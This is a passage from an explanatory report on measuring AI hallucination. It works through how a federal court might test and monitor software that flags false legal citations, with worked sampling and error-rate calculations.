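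A rule designed to help testers would require a record of the prompt, the output, the model's version and whether the model could search the web. Court rulings often leave out even the name of the tool. Hoefer reports that, under the federal guidance, developers should preserve evidence and reconstruct what their agents did, so regulators could ask for similar records about serious fabrications. To calculate a failure rate, testers would still need a separate count of how many times the model was used.

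### A field-calibrated test of a citation checker

In a field-calibrated test, evaluators use measurements from real use to predict how a system will perform there, then check the prediction. Suppose a federal court wants software to look for false citations in the briefs it receives. The court would first define the use as checking complete briefs filed there, using the databases its clerks have, so a score on two-citation excerpts would not be enough.

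The court would then draw briefs at random until it had about 10,000 citations and have clerks check every one, including those the software had passed. At five minutes each, this would take one person about five months. The court would learn how many citations contain errors and how often the software raises false alarms.

If only 1% of the citations contained errors, however, the sample would include about 100 false ones, so a recall of 83% would be uncertain by at least 7 percentage points either way. The court could measure recall more precisely by adding false citations from past rulings, as long as it left them out when estimating how common errors are. It could then adjust recall to match the mix of errors in the random sample.

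The court would also need to measure the clerks' own mistakes, or those of an AI grader that replaced some of them. The formula used earlier for OpenAI's grader can be rearranged to correct for these mistakes. If *m* is the share of all citations marked as false, and *s* and *f* are again the shares of false and correct ones that the grader marks, the true error rate is

*e* = (*m* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

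If the grader marks 1.5% of citations as false, catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly marks 1% of the correct ones, the estimated share of false citations is about 0.6%. If it wrongly marks only 0.5% of the correct ones, the estimate rises to 1.1%, so a mistake of half a percentage point in measuring that rate would nearly double the estimate.

Experts should help write the grading rules as well as apply them. Norman and colleagues developed 64 questions on voting procedures and medical diagnosis and concluded that hallucination scores lack validity when experts join too late. For citations, lawyers would need to decide in advance whether a slightly wrong page number matters as much as a misdescribed ruling. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that hallucination detectors perform worse when the labels contain realistic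 mistakes. Earlier benchmarks had not supplied such labels for these tests.

Before the court turned the software on, the vendor would publish a forecast. If 1% of citations contained errors, and the software caught 83% of those errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct citations, the vendor would predict about 580 flags per 10,000 citations. About one in seven of those flags would identify a real error. The vendor would give a range for each figure and record the software version.

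After a few months, the clerks would check a new random sample in the same way, again including unflagged citations. If the software had raised 1,200 flags per 10,000 citations while the share of false citations was still 1%, most of the extra flags would have to be false alarms. The vendor could then look for a cause, such as more obscure cases or gaps in the databases, and add the wrongly flagged citations to its next test.
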